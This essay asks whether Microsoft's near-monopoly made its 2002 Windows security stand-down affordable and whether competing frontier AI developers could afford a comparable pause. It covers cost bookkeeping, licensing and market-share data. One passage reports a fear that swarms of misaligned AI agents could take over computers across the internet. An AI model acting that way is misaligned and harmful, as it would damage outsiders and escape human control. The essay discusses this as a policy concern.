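# Did near-monopoly let Microsoft afford its 2002 security stand-down, and can competing AI developers afford one?

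## The claim, and what it means to afford a stop

In February and March 2002, Microsoft halted most new work on Windows, the operating system that ran on the great majority of personal computers, and had about 8,500 engineers learn secure programming and search old code for flaws. The company had planned for the halt to last one month, but it took nearly two. Fisher (2002) reported in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* that Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, put the cost of the wider security effort at more than $100 million, most of it from the halt. A stand-down is a halt of this kind, in which a firm stops developing new things so that the same staff can work on security or safety.

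Microsoft may have been able to afford its 2002 security stand-down because it had a near-monopoly. A federal court had found in 2000 that the company repeatedly abused a monopoly, as The New York Times recalled in *Bill Gates warns AI Is more dangerous than big tech will admit*. Customers of a near-monopolist have few alternatives, so the firm can leave its product unimproved for two months and expect to keep them. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, compete closely and draw on outside capital. If near-monopoly made the stand-down possible, these developers should be unable to copy it. The open questions are whether near-monopoly did make it possible, whether frontier developers are in fact unable to copy it, and whether the second claim follows from the first.

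Many people in the AI industry already hold something like the second half of the claim. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. Signatories included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the problem as one in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. In a June post, which the Internet Governance Project (2026) quoted with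 some scepticism, Anthropic had similarly written that without global coordination, firms and governments will make hard safety decisions under competitive and geopolitical pressure. In legal scholarship, Felstead's (2025) *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* also warns that commercial competition may start a race to the bottom on safety.

Gates himself, speaking to GeekWire in August 2026, described AI executives who say that "if everybody else would slow down, maybe I would, too".

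David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026, does not accept this. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they are the frontier and can slow down without an antitrust waiver or a government approval process, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Elsewhere he called the market a duopoly in which the two companies lead on market share, revenue growth and model capability, according to *AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. A firm can also do very well despite having close rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, deplores an outright race for market share and investors' cash, and adds that Anthropic is winning it, has had two profitable quarters and is preparing to go public.

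The employees' statement is good evidence of what people inside these companies believe, but weaker evidence of what a company would lose by stopping, because nobody who signed it estimated how many customers or how much funding that would be.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

"Microsoft could stop because of its monopoly" can mean at least three things, and different facts would refute each of them.

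The claim can mean that Microsoft could stop *only* because of its monopoly, which makes monopoly a necessary condition. A single firm in a contested market that halted development for a comparable time and kept its customers and funding would be enough to refute this. So would a part of Microsoft that joined the stand-down although its own customers had good alternatives. The forecast that competing AI developers can't afford a stop depends on this reading more than its supporters may notice. Even if every monopolist can afford to stop, other firms might be able to as well, because cash, long contracts or a technical lead might protect them. To infer from Microsoft's case that AI developers can't afford a stop, one has to show that only a monopoly would protect them.

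A second meaning is that monopoly was sufficient for a stand-down. But Microsoft had its monopoly in 2000 and 2001 and did not stand down in either year, so something other than market position must have changed. The halt came after Gates told employees to concentrate on security even if that meant pausing new features, an instruction that InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* describes.

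Monopoly may also discourage a company from deciding to stop. A. J. Grotto, a former senior White House director for cyber policy, argued that Microsoft has only a weak incentive to improve security unless its customers might look elsewhere. Schneier (2024), in *Microsoft and Security Incentives*, quoted this argument and concluded that breaking up the technology monopolies would help security. On this view, the captive customers who help a company afford a stop also remove a reason to make one. Grotto was talking about Microsoft in 2024, so his remark is not direct evidence about 2002, but his reasoning does not depend on the year. Someone could still make the narrower claim that monopoly was enough to let Microsoft *afford* a stop, whatever made the company want one. Only a firm that was well sheltered from competition and still suffered badly after stopping would count against that claim.

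The mildest meaning is that monopoly made the stop cheaper. If so, other firms might still be able to stop, and Microsoft might still have needed another motive. The claim would be false if Windows customers would have waited out a two-month freeze even without the monopoly, for instance because no rival could have won them over in eight weeks. This meaning is the hardest of the three to refute, but it is of little use without an estimate of how much monopoly saved Microsoft, since a saving of $10 million would explain almost nothing and one of $10 billion would explain a great deal.

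The claim about AI developers needs the same care. Saying that they cannot stop is much stronger than saying that stopping costs them more than it cost Microsoft, but people often treat evidence for the second claim as evidence for the first.

### The cost of a stop

A simple piece of bookkeeping makes the claim testable:

**cost of a stop = direct cost of idle or diverted staff and machines + profit on delayed sales + lasting value of customers lost + dearer finance**

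The direct cost of a two-month stop is what the company spends on staff and machines that would otherwise have been building the next product, which now takes two more months of wages to finish. Sales of that product also start two months later, so the company loses any profit it would have made in that time and doesn't recover through later sales. If customers leave for a rival, the company loses the profit from all the years they would have stayed. Raising money also becomes more expensive if lenders or shareholders see more risk and ask for a higher return, or if the company must sell a larger share of itself to raise the same sum.

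This cost must be weighed against the harm that the stop avoids. Some of that harm would have fallen on the firm, through lawsuits, lost trust or staff leaving. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported an argument by Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, that OpenAI would have lost still more researchers without the pause it announced in August 2026. If Freedman is right, keeping those researchers offset part of the pause's cost. Much of the harm, though, would fall on outsiders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most of that loss would fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders of the company responsible.

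A firm can afford a stop if its cash, earnings and credit cover the cost. It has a commercial reason to stop only if carrying on would harm it by more than that cost. A firm may meet either condition without meeting the other. Each extra month of a stop also costs more as rivals improve their products, so a firm that can afford two months may not be able to afford a year.

### An invented example

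Two hypothetical firms differ only in how easily their customers can leave. Each firm has 1,000 customers, and each customer brings in $5 million a year after the cost of serving it, or $5 billion in total. Each firm spends $4.5 billion a year on staff, buildings and machines however many customers it has, which leaves a profit of $500 million. The average customer would stay another three years. Each firm has $1 billion in cash and $2 billion of debt to renew.

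Each firm now takes 3,000 engineers off new work for two months, at a cost of $20,000 a month per engineer. The sheltered firm loses 1% of its customers, while the exposed firm loses 20% and its lenders ask for three percentage points more interest.

| Cost over three years, in $ million | Sheltered firm, loses 1% | Exposed firm, loses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Two months of the engineers' pay | 120 | 120 |
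| Profit on a new version that comes two months late | 30 | 30 |
| Income from the customers lost | 150 | 3,000 |
| Extra interest | 0 | 180 |
| **Total** | **300** | **3,330** |

The sheltered firm's yearly profit falls from $500 million to $450 million. The exposed firm loses $1 billion of income a year and pays $60 million more in interest, which turns its profit into a yearly loss of $560 million. It runs out of cash before the end of the second year. With these figures, a firm's profit disappears once it loses a tenth of its customers.

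The engineers' pay is 40% of the sheltered firm's bill and less than 4% of the exposed firm's. Fisher compared Microsoft's $100 million with a quarterly profit of more than $1.5 billion and fairly judged the sum "hardly ruinous", but the $100 million covers only the engineers' pay, the first line of the table. It doesn't measure how many customers Microsoft lost in 2002, or would have lost had they been freer to leave, and the whole explanation depends on those losses.

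### What decides how many customers leave

Economists have several terms for the factors that determine whether a loss is 1% or 20%. One is *market power*, the ability to raise prices or let quality slip without losing many customers. It comes in degrees, and monopoly is the extreme case.

A *switching cost* is the money, time and risk involved in moving to a rival product. For a company running Windows in 2002, this meant buying new software, retraining staff and risking that something important would stop working. Sellers can deliberately make switching harder. *CyberInsecurity* (2003), a report on the dangers of Microsoft's dominance, accuses the company in its introduction of building needless complexity into its operating system to keep computer makers and users away from competitors. The accusation comes from declared critics of Microsoft, though they base it partly on the record of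 the antitrust trial.

A product has a *network effect* when it becomes more useful as more people use it. Programmers wrote for Windows because it had the users, and their programs gave more people a reason to buy it. Even a rival with a better operating system would have had to win over both groups at once, which it could hardly have done in two months.

*Multi-homing* means using several suppliers at once. A business that already divides its work between AI models can quickly shift more of it from one to another. This exposes a developer that stops, but it also makes the loss easier to reverse, since customers can return as quickly as they left. When switching costs are high, few customers leave, but those who do have little reason to incur those costs again to return. The relevant loss is therefore the *lasting* value of lost customers, which may be much smaller than the dip in sales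 during the stop.

A developer's *lead*, the time a rival would need to match its best model, can also protect it during a stop. If rivals don't speed up, a developer six months ahead that stops for two months is still four months ahead when it resumes, but one that was only a month ahead is now a month behind. Stopping uses up some of the lead, whereas switching costs mostly remain afterwards. *Market shelter* means whatever keeps a firm's customers and funding in place while it stops, including a lead, switching costs, long contracts and cash. The claim about Microsoft concerns only one source of shelter.

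### Four kinds of stop

People use "pause" for very different things, and the items of the bill vary with them.

| Kind of stop | What halts | What carries on | Where the cost appears first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature freeze | New functions in a product | Sales and repair of the existing version | The next version is late |
| Training pause | Some or all training of new models | Sales of existing models | Idle machines, then a late next model |
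| Release delay | Sale of a model already trained | Training, and the developer's own use of the model | Profit on a product already paid for |
| Withdrawal | Sale of a product that customers already use | Other products and development | Revenue and customers, at once |

Microsoft's stand-down was a feature freeze. The company kept selling Windows throughout, so customers lost nothing they already had. The closest equivalent for an AI developer is to pause training, move its researchers to safety work and keep selling its existing models. One difference is that the developer's very expensive computers would sit idle unless it used them to serve customers or run safety experiments.

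OpenAI combined two kinds of stop in August 2026, when it paused some model work and slowed the release of a model named Astra. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have released models to selected partners first, which delays release for everyone else, and Axios noted that neither company was stopping. Withdrawal is harsher, because customers must find a substitute the same day. The US government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Because Anthropic did not choose that withdrawal, it can only be evidence of what a stop costs, not of a developer's willingness to make one.

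The bill also depends on who stops. In a unilateral pause, one developer halts while its rivals continue, and every item of the bill applies. In a joint slowdown, all the leading developers accept a slower pace, by agreement or by law, so customers have no faster-moving rival to go to and the third item shrinks towards nothing. Amodei argues for a joint slowdown on the ground that coordination would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Under the "pacing" he proposes, developers would keep training models but take long enough over each one to make it safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

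## What Microsoft stopped in 2002, and what it cost

Microsoft held a smaller stand-down before the Windows one. In late 2001 the team building .NET, its new platform for writing and running programs, stopped development to look for security flaws before release. Between one and two thousand people took part. Michael Howard, who trained the team's engineers, recalled in a Microsoft retrospective twenty years later that two worms (self-spreading programs) had hit the company's products that year. Some customers were rethinking their use of its web server as a result. Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, said in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that the .NET halt went well enough for his colleagues to draw up a similar plan for Windows in December, which senior managers approved.

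Gates's memo followed on 15 January 2002. In it, published in full in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), he made "Trustworthy Computing" the company's highest priority and told staff to put security before new features wherever the two conflicted. His reason was partly commercial, since he thought that without trust, people would be unwilling or unable to use the rest of Microsoft's work. This suggests he did not see all of Microsoft's customers as captive, although he was thinking largely of .NET, which customers had yet to adopt.

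The memo contained no order to stop coding. Brian Valentine, who ran the Windows division, gave that order in an internal email, and Gates backed it within a week, SQL Server head Gordon Mangione told Hicks (2002) in *SQL Server Boss Gives a Sneak Peek*. The halt began 17 days after the memo. InternetNews mistakenly dated the memo to January 2001, which would mean that Microsoft waited a year before acting on it.

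### February, and then March

Microsoft planned to stop only for February. The New York Times reported on 17 January that 7,000 programmers would do so, according to USENIX's talk slide *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*. On 11 February, *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (Cherry, 2002) described a one-month suspension of work on Windows .NET Server, the successor to Windows 2000 Server and the next Windows version due for release.

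About four instructors trained 8,500 people in the last week of January, filling a room for 950 ten times. From 1 February the Windows teams worked only on security. They began with threat models, which set out how an attacker might reach each part of the system and how much damage could follow. Developers then reviewed the code, and a database recorded which person signed off each file in Windows. Testers attacked the product, while designers looked for features to switch off or run with fewer privileges. Microsoft (2003) reported that threat modelling turned up half of all the bugs found.

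By the end of March the teams had made a batch of design changes and knew what else they had to fix. They did much of that work later, within the normal development cycle, so the security effort kept slowing new work after the halt ended.

Besides the new server, Microsoft suspended work on the next service packs (bundles of fixes) for Windows XP and Windows 2000, according to Thurrott's *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (2002). But it kept selling and supporting Office, Windows XP, which had come out in late 2001, and the rest of its catalogue. It also released a new version of Visual Studio, its programming tool, in February. Microsoft's *Security Headlines Archive* lists a service pack for .NET on 20 March, with some fixes unrelated to security, and a patch for the Internet Explorer browser on 28 March.

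Other product teams paused development later. Lipner named Visual Studio, the SQL Server database, the Exchange mail server, Commerce Server and Office, which took turns stopping for one to two months each between March and July. He did not name the Xbox games console or the MSN internet service. Microsoft therefore never stopped all its development at once.

### Why the figures differ

The best-known figures, 8,500 engineers and more than $100 million, come from an email Gates sent to customers on 18 July 2002. A copy is in the mailing-list archive of KCLUG (2002), a Linux users' group.

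Later accounts raised the number of people to 11,000. In an interview that Microsoft (2003) published on the memo's first anniversary, a manager gave that as the number of people who had received the security training. This is consistent with the earlier number, since Gates had mentioned several thousand trainees outside Windows. By April, however, Microsoft was saying in its publicity for the new server that 11,000 Windows engineers had stood down, probably confusing those who took the course with those who stopped work. The reported length of the halt also grew, to 10 weeks in the same publicity and 10 to 12 weeks in Thurrott's account. Lipner's dates give a little over eight weeks, or about nine with the training. Howard and Lipner (2003), who both worked on the push, put it at two months in *Inside the Windows security push*.

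The cost is less certain. Fisher took the $100 million as the cost of the whole security effort up to July, but Gates gave it as the cost of the stand-down. Divided among 8,500 engineers, it comes to about $11,800 each for two months, or about $70,000 a year. That looks like pay with little added for offices, equipment or benefits, so the full cost was probably higher.

In early 2003, Redmond Channel Partner's *Managing Expectations on Trustworthy Computing* put the cost of Trustworthy Computing's first year, which included the later halts in other teams, at $200 million. Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, gave the same figure when he launched the new server that April, according to MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003). The January interview had put the Windows division's share at more than $100 million, so the $200 million need not contradict Gates's figure.

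### The cost against Microsoft's accounts

Microsoft's (2002) income statement covers the year to 30 June 2002, which includes the whole Windows stand-down. The table compares both cost figures with that statement and with the company's cash, from the five-year summary in Microsoft (2002).

| Fiscal 2002 | $ million | $100 million as a share | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 28,365 | 0.35% | 0.71% |
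| Research and development | 4,307 | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Operating income | 11,910 | 0.84% | 1.7% |
| Cash and short-term investments | 38,652 | 0.26% | 0.52% |

Part of the $200 million falls in the following fiscal year, so percentages based on it are only approximate. Interest and dividends on Microsoft's investments came to $2,119 million in fiscal 2002, according to Microsoft's (2002) discussion of its results. At that rate, the investments earned $100 million every 17 days. Microsoft also wrote $4.3 billion off the value of its investments that year, mostly in AT&T and other telecommunications firms, and still made a net profit of $7.8 billion.

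These figures give the direct cost, the first of the four terms in the cost of a stop. The second, profit on delayed sales, is harder to estimate because the new server was late for several reasons. On 28 February, the last day of the planned halt, Microsoft moved the server's release from the first half of 2002 to the second. *Security Initiative Delays .Net Server* (Galli, 2002) reported that Microsoft cited security as one of its reasons. But the product manager, Bob O'Brien, said the delay was mainly for tuning performance, according to AccessWDUN's *Microsoft to delay server software* (2002). Microsoft had also missed its first target, the end of 2001, before the security work on Windows began. It later missed two more, for a total of three delays, according to CRN's *Windows.Net Server 2003 Pushed Back To April*.

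Windows Server 2003 went on sale on 24 April 2003, nearly ten months after the last date promised before the halt. The halt can directly explain about two of those months. Microsoft's group for servers, databases, programming tools and related services had revenue of $5.11 billion in fiscal 2002. If the new server would have added 10% to that, or $511 million a year, a two-month delay would have postponed about $85 million of revenue, and a ten-month delay about $430 million. The 10% assumption is generous, since customers could still buy Windows 2000 Server and many would have upgraded later. Reviewers also considered the new version a modest improvement, and MCPmag's *OS Delay a Good Sign for Trustworthy Computing* (2002) noted that its delay caused none of the alarm that had met the delays of Windows 2000.

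Long contracts further reduced the effect. Under a licensing scheme Microsoft launched in October 2001, customers could pay for the right to install any new release that came out during their contract. Microsoft received that money whether a release was early or late.

Microsoft's accounts show no sign of the third term, lost customers. Earnings per share for January to March 2002, the quarter of the stand-down, rose to 49 cents from 44 cents a year earlier, according to Microsoft's (2002) quarterly filing. In the next quarter, revenue from desktop operating systems was up 20%, as Microsoft announced in July. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Windows XP was only a few months old and still selling strongly, and a customer who decided in March 2002 to leave might have taken years to do so. The timing was also lucky for the desktop business, because no new desktop version was due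 before 2003. The halt instead delayed the server product, which faced stronger competition.

The fourth term, higher financing costs, was zero. Microsoft had no material long-term debt, generated $14.5 billion of cash from operations and bought back 123 million shares during the year. A firm with that much cash could have paid for a two-month halt even without market power. But two-thirds of Microsoft's revenue came from desktop Windows and from Office and other desktop programs, so the cash came largely from its market position.

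The database team's halt is a useful comparison because SQL Server had strong rivals in Oracle and IBM. Microsoft took all of the team's 1,000 developers off new work for three months from mid-March, and they reviewed all five million lines of code. The test version of the next release, code-named Yukon, slipped from late 2002 to early 2003, according to eWeek's *Security Overhaul to Postpone SQL Server*. Other accounts say the halt lasted one to two months, perhaps because they count only the code audit. Mangione accepted the delay and called the decision easy. As with the server, longer delays had other causes. *Yukon Delayed by Integration Issues* (Galli, 2003) reported that in June 2003 Microsoft moved Yukon's release from spring to the second half of 2004 so that it would work with a new Visual Studio.

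### Security afterwards

The stand-down seems to have made Windows Server 2003 safer, though most of the evidence is Microsoft's own. Gates told customers in March 2004 that the company had issued 9 "critical" or "important" security bulletins in the product's first 320 days, compared with 40 for Windows 2000 Server, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Gates Makes Case for Progress by Microsoft on Security* (2004). Critics objected that the rating scale had changed between the two products. Microsoft replied in *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that its staff had re-rated the older bulletins on the new scale. Bulletin counts are also an imperfect measure because, as the security analyst Russ Cooper told Swoyer (2003) in *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress*, Microsoft fixed some flaws without announcing them. Microsoft's total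 number of bulletins rose from 60 in 2001 to 72 in 2002. Products already in use remained exposed, and in January 2003 a worm called SQL Slammer infected an estimated 75,000 systems through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier.

### Windows XP Service Pack 2 and the wait for Longhorn

The 2002 review had concentrated on unreleased software, so customers had to upgrade to get most of the benefit. In 2003, after further attacks, Microsoft set out to harden Windows XP with a free update, Service Pack 2. The update included a rebuilt firewall and blocked many unsafe downloads. Microsoft had planned to release it in the spring of 2004 but did not finish it until August.

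This work disrupted Microsoft's plans more than the stand-down had. The first service pack for Windows Server 2003 slipped to 2005, more than a year late, and two other versions of Windows slipped with it, according to MCPmag's *Springboard Upends the Microsoft Roadmap* (2004). The most disrupted product was Longhorn, the successor to Windows XP, which Microsoft later named Vista.

| When | Target for Longhorn | Main reason for the change |
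|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 2003 | |
| April 2002 | After 2003 | Late server release and a more ambitious design |
| May 2003 | 2005 | |
| April 2004 | "Probably" 2006 | Staff moved to Service Pack 2 |
| August 2004 | Second half of 2006 | A fresh start on the code |

Longhorn's first delay had little to do with security. Longhorn had to wait for Windows .NET Server, which was late only partly because of the stand-down. Longhorn had also grown from an interim release into a much larger project, as Bekker explained in *Windows .NET Server Delays Complicate Longhorn Schedule* (2002).

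Microsoft gave two different explanations for the move to 2006. In mid-2004 it said that Service Pack 2 had needed Longhorn's developers. A year later Jim Allchin, the executive in charge of Windows, told Guth (2005, *Battling Google, Microsoft Changes How It Builds Software*) that he had gone to Gates in July 2004 and said Longhorn was not going to work. Some 4,000 engineers were writing code for it every day, and the faults that appeared when their pieces were combined took so long to trace that Microsoft could not get the whole system to run properly. The company threw out years of code and started again from a cleaner version of Windows that it had developed for servers. It also dropped WinFS, a new way of storing and searching files that Gates had particularly wanted.

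The two explanations overlap, because Allchin had also had to divert top engineers to fix security problems in older versions. But Microsoft's statements from before the restart make it possible to estimate roughly how much each contributed. Its spokesmen said that moving staff to Service Pack 2 had delayed Longhorn's first test version to early 2005. IT World Canada gives the earlier target as mid-2004, and InternetNews' *Microsoft Keeps Longhorn Release Schedule Obscure* (2004) gives it as late 2004, so the delay was roughly three to nine months. Adding the full two months of the stand-down brings the total to eleven months at most, out of a slip of about three years. By this estimate, security caused less than a third of the delay, and Longhorn's growing ambitions and unworkable code caused most of the rest. The estimate would be wrong if Longhorn's best engineers would have caught its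 problems sooner had they stayed.

The desktop business went without a new version of Windows for about three years longer than planned, a delay about eighteen times as long as the stand-down. Customers had to wait the whole time, although Microsoft had not chosen most of the delay. In September 2005, Guth still saw little short-term danger to the company's near-monopoly. But rivals had gained ground in other ways. Mozilla, a small browser maker, had already released features that Microsoft was planning for Longhorn, and Google was moving into the desktop search that WinFS would have provided.

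## Microsoft's market in 2002: where customers were captive and where they could leave

Microsoft kept its desktop customers even though they waited three extra years for Longhorn. But the product it held back in 2002 was a server system, which runs the computers behind websites, databases and company networks, and server customers had choices that desktop customers didn't.

### The desktop

The fullest evidence on the desktop comes from the antitrust case that the US government and a group of states brought against Microsoft in 1998. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's 1999 *Findings of Fact* defined the market as operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs, which excluded Apple's machines. Microsoft's share of that market had exceeded 90% every year for a decade and had recently reached at least 95%. With Apple included, it was still well above 80%.

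Customers are not captive to a firm with a large market share if they can leave as soon as its product disappoints them. In *U.S. v. Microsoft Corp* (2001), the D.C. Circuit upheld the finding that Microsoft had monopoly power. The court asked whether a firm had a dominant share and whether barriers kept new rivals from responding in time if the firm raised its price.

The main barrier protecting Windows was a network effect between users and programmers, which the trial judge called the *applications barrier to entry*. A program is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy, so its maker wants as many buyers as possible and writes for Windows first. The maker will pay to adapt the program to another system only if it expects enough extra sales. A new operating system has few users, so few software firms want to be the first to support it, though many might if others did. Paying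 them all to support it would cost the newcomer far more than it could hope to earn.

IBM tried to overcome this barrier in the mid-1990s. It spent tens of millions of dollars attracting programmers to its OS/2 Warp operating system and trying to copy part of Windows so that Windows programs would run on it. At its peak, OS/2 had 10% of the market and about 2,500 programs, compared with more than 70,000 for Windows. IBM stopped trying to attract programmers in 1996. Apple's operating system had over 12,000 programs and still was not an acceptable substitute for most Windows users.

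The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised this finding in *Microsoft's Applications Barrier to Entry*, whose subtitle refers to "the missing 70,000 programs". The exact number matters little here, because a rival could not have assembled even a few thousand programs during a two-month stop.

The District Court estimated that a new rival would need at least a few years to become a real alternative. It also found that Microsoft could cut its investment in innovation significantly and still face no such alternative for several years. This is close to a judicial finding that Microsoft could afford to pause desktop development. But the judge was not considering a security halt, and he thought Microsoft had good reason to keep innovating, since better products would postpone competition further. His evidence ended in July 1999, but Microsoft's dominance had not weakened by the time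 of the stand-down. The market research firm IDC put Windows at 93.2% of new desktop systems in 2001 and 93.8% in 2002, with Apple and Linux, a free operating system, each just under 3% (Bekker 2003, *IDC*).

Most people who bought a PC did not choose its operating system, because the manufacturer had already installed Windows. Manufacturers felt they had to offer Windows. IBM calculated in 1995 that its PC business would lose 70% to 90% of its sales without Windows 95, even though IBM owned a competing operating system. In fiscal 2002 PC makers paid Microsoft $9.0 billion, nearly a third of its revenue, according to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2002). Someone who bought a PC in March 2002 usually paid for Windows whether or not Microsoft's engineers were writing new features that month.

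Desktop customers could easily keep their old version of Windows instead of buying a new one, because software doesn't wear out. Microsoft could therefore lose upgrade sales from a late release even if nobody moved to a rival. But PC owners replaced their machines fairly often in those years, and the licence did not let them transfer their old copy to the new machine.

### Contracts that paid between releases

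Businesses that bought licences in bulk had more freedom to delay upgrades. They had usually been able to upgrade for 40% to 70% of the price of a new copy, according to Directions on Microsoft's *The Software Assurance Upgrade Program* (2003). Microsoft's October 2001 licensing scheme, Licensing 6.0, replaced most of these discounts with Software Assurance, a prepaid right to upgrades. Customers paid 25% or 29% of the software's original cost each year for two or three years, according to Pinsent Masons' *Deadline looms for Microsoft's new licensing model*. Those who did not join by 31 July 2002 faced paying full price for their next upgrade.

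So the stand-down fell in the middle of the sign-up period, when many customers were already angry about the terms. The technology advisory firm Gartner estimated that some businesses would pay 68% to 107% more for Office under the new plan, according to IT World Canada's *Microsoft users bristle as license deadline looms*. CRN's *Survey* reported a poll of 1,400 businesses in which 36% said they would not join the plan and 38% were looking for alternatives to Microsoft's products.

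Many customers signed anyway. In the year to June 2002, the money Microsoft had taken in under volume licences but not yet counted as revenue rose from $1.9 billion to $4.2 billion, according to the notes to its accounts. Some of that rise came after the stand-down, as the deadline approached. IDC also attributed part of a 12.4% rise in Windows revenue in 2002 to the new licensing. The gap between what customers told pollsters and what they then paid suggests that many wanted to leave but could not do so cheaply.

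These contracts protected Microsoft's desktop business more than its server business. In June 2002 the company had $7.7 billion in unearned revenue, from volume licences and other sources. The group that sold servers and programming tools accounted for $791 million of that, about 10%, but brought in 18% of the company's revenue.

This protection was also temporary. Many customers had joined an older two-year upgrade plan just before it closed in 2002, and their payments still made up about 6% of Microsoft's revenue in the following quarter. Microsoft expected only 10% to 30% of them to take up Software Assurance when the older plan ran out, according to *Revenue Recognized from Licensing Transition* (Directions on Microsoft, 2004). They had received no new desktop version of Windows during those two years. Prepayment could sustain Microsoft's revenue through a two-month halt, but customers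 who had paid in advance for upgrades they did not receive could stop paying and keep using Windows.

### Servers and web servers

The District Court left server systems out of the market it examined because a home or office user would not buy an expensive server just to avoid paying more for desktop Windows. Servers therefore did not limit what Microsoft could charge PC users. The court did not need to decide whether Microsoft had power over server customers, so its monopoly finding does not cover the product that the stand-down delayed.

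Microsoft told its shareholders in 2002 that the server market was "highly competitive", and its annual filing said that PC operating systems faced substantial competition too. The company had just lost an antitrust case, so it had an obvious reason to make both claims. Outside figures support the claim about servers but not the one about PCs.

IDC counted new paid licences for server operating systems, about 5.7 million a year. The main rivals to Windows were Linux, Novell's NetWare and Unix, an older family of systems that IBM, Sun and others sold. IDC first put the Windows share for 2001 at 49% (Bekker, 2002, in *IDC*) and later raised it to 50.5%. The count understates Linux because it leaves out free downloads, according to InformationWeek's *Windows And Linux Gain Ground*. It also understates Unix, which ran on fewer but more expensive machines. Windows servers did not overtake Unix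 servers in revenue until 2005, according to Sinkevicius (2006), in *Windows Server in 1st place in World Wide Server Market*.

Web servers, the programs that send pages to visitors' browsers, were an even harder market for Microsoft. Its product, Internet Information Server (IIS), came with its server system, and its chief rival, Apache, was free. The internet research firm Netcraft contacted every website it could find and recorded which server software responded (*March 2003 Web Server Survey*, 2003). It also published a narrower count of "active" sites, which excluded most placeholder pages. Netcraft's figures for the end of 2001 come from *January 2002 Netcraft Web Server Survey* (Prettejohn, 2002), and its figures for all sites a year later come from InternetNews.

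| Measure | Period | Microsoft | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| New paid server licences | 2001 (first estimate) | 49% | Linux 25.7%, NetWare 11.7%, Unix 11.6% |
| New paid server licences | 2002 | 55.1% | Linux 23.1%, Unix 11%, NetWare 9.9% |
| All websites | December 2001 | 30.8% | Apache 56.5% |
| All websites | December 2002 | 27.6% | Apache 62.0% |
| Active websites | December 2001 | 26.6% | Apache 63.3% |
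| Active websites | February 2003 | 24.8% | Apache 66.8% |

Microsoft gained ground in server licences during the year of the stand-down and lost some in web servers. Monthly changes in its share of all websites can mislead, because one large hosting company can move all its customers' sites at once. Microsoft's share rose to 34% in March 2002, while the Windows teams were still at a halt, as Bekker (2002) reported in *IIS Gains in Monthly Netcraft Survey*, but it fell back to 32% in April. A year earlier, Netcraft had attributed about 600,000 of Microsoft's sites to one company's network, according to Linux Today's *The January 2001 Netcraft Web Server Survey is out* (2001). In the same survey, Microsoft had 49% of the sites that handled encrypted transactions, so its web server, IIS, was much stronger among online sellers than among websites as a whole.

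Microsoft had also kept its share of the competitive server market through a longer delay, the two-year wait for Windows 2000. Its share of server shipments stayed at 37% in 1998 and 1999, then rose to 41% in 2000, the year of the release, and to about 50% in 2001. An earlier release might have brought those gains forward, but since Microsoft didn't lose share during the wait, it is unlikely to have lost many server customers because of a two-month halt.

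### Customers who could leave

The worms of 2001, Code Red and Nimda, gave web-server customers a strong reason to switch. On 19 September Gartner advised businesses that both worms had hit to "immediately investigate alternatives to IIS", naming Apache and iPlanet. Its analyst John Pescatore conceded that the rivals had security holes too, but he thought IIS was more expensive to run because it needed a new patch almost every week, according to Bekker (2001), in *Gartner*. He expected the worms to keep coming until Microsoft had completely rewritten and publicly tested the product. Within two weeks, Starnix's *Toronto Firm Eases Web-Security Migration* (2001) advertised a service to move companies from IIS to Apache, though nobody could have sold a comparable service to the average user of desktop Windows.

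Few customers took the advice at once. Netcraft's September survey found no mass departure (Redmond Magazine, *Netcraft*, 2001). In October, 131,417 sites replaced IIS with something else (Bekker, *Netcraft on IIS*, 2001), about 1.4% of the sites Netcraft had found running Microsoft's software a month before. Over the same month, the number of active sites on Microsoft's software fell by about 305,000, or 8% (Netcraft, 2001). By December that number had recovered almost completely, but Apache had grown faster, and Microsoft's share was still nearly two percentage points lower than in October.

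Many of the sites that went offline had probably not moved to a rival. Netcraft found that owners had taken down IIS sites at some 80,000 internet addresses after a second version of Code Red appeared. Only 2,000 of those addresses came back running a competing product, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *Survey*. Some owners may have reopened elsewhere, but Netcraft thought it more likely that they had closed the sites or blocked outside access. Its spokesman, Mike Prettejohn, attributed the reluctance to switch more to psychology than to technology. Even with a free and popular alternative available, many customers put up with months of serious security trouble before leaving, if they left at all. A firm in such a market can pause briefly with less risk of losing customers than the number of its rivals suggests.

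### Who paid, and why Microsoft stopped

These facts could mean that desktop profits paid for a halt that a separate server company could not have afforded. Microsoft's profits were certainly uneven across its segments. The table uses figures from Microsoft's *Note 21-Segment Information*, which groups products slightly differently from the accounts published in 2002.

| Fiscal 2002, $ million | Revenue | Operating income |
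|---|---|---|
| Desktop Windows | 9,350 | 7,529 |
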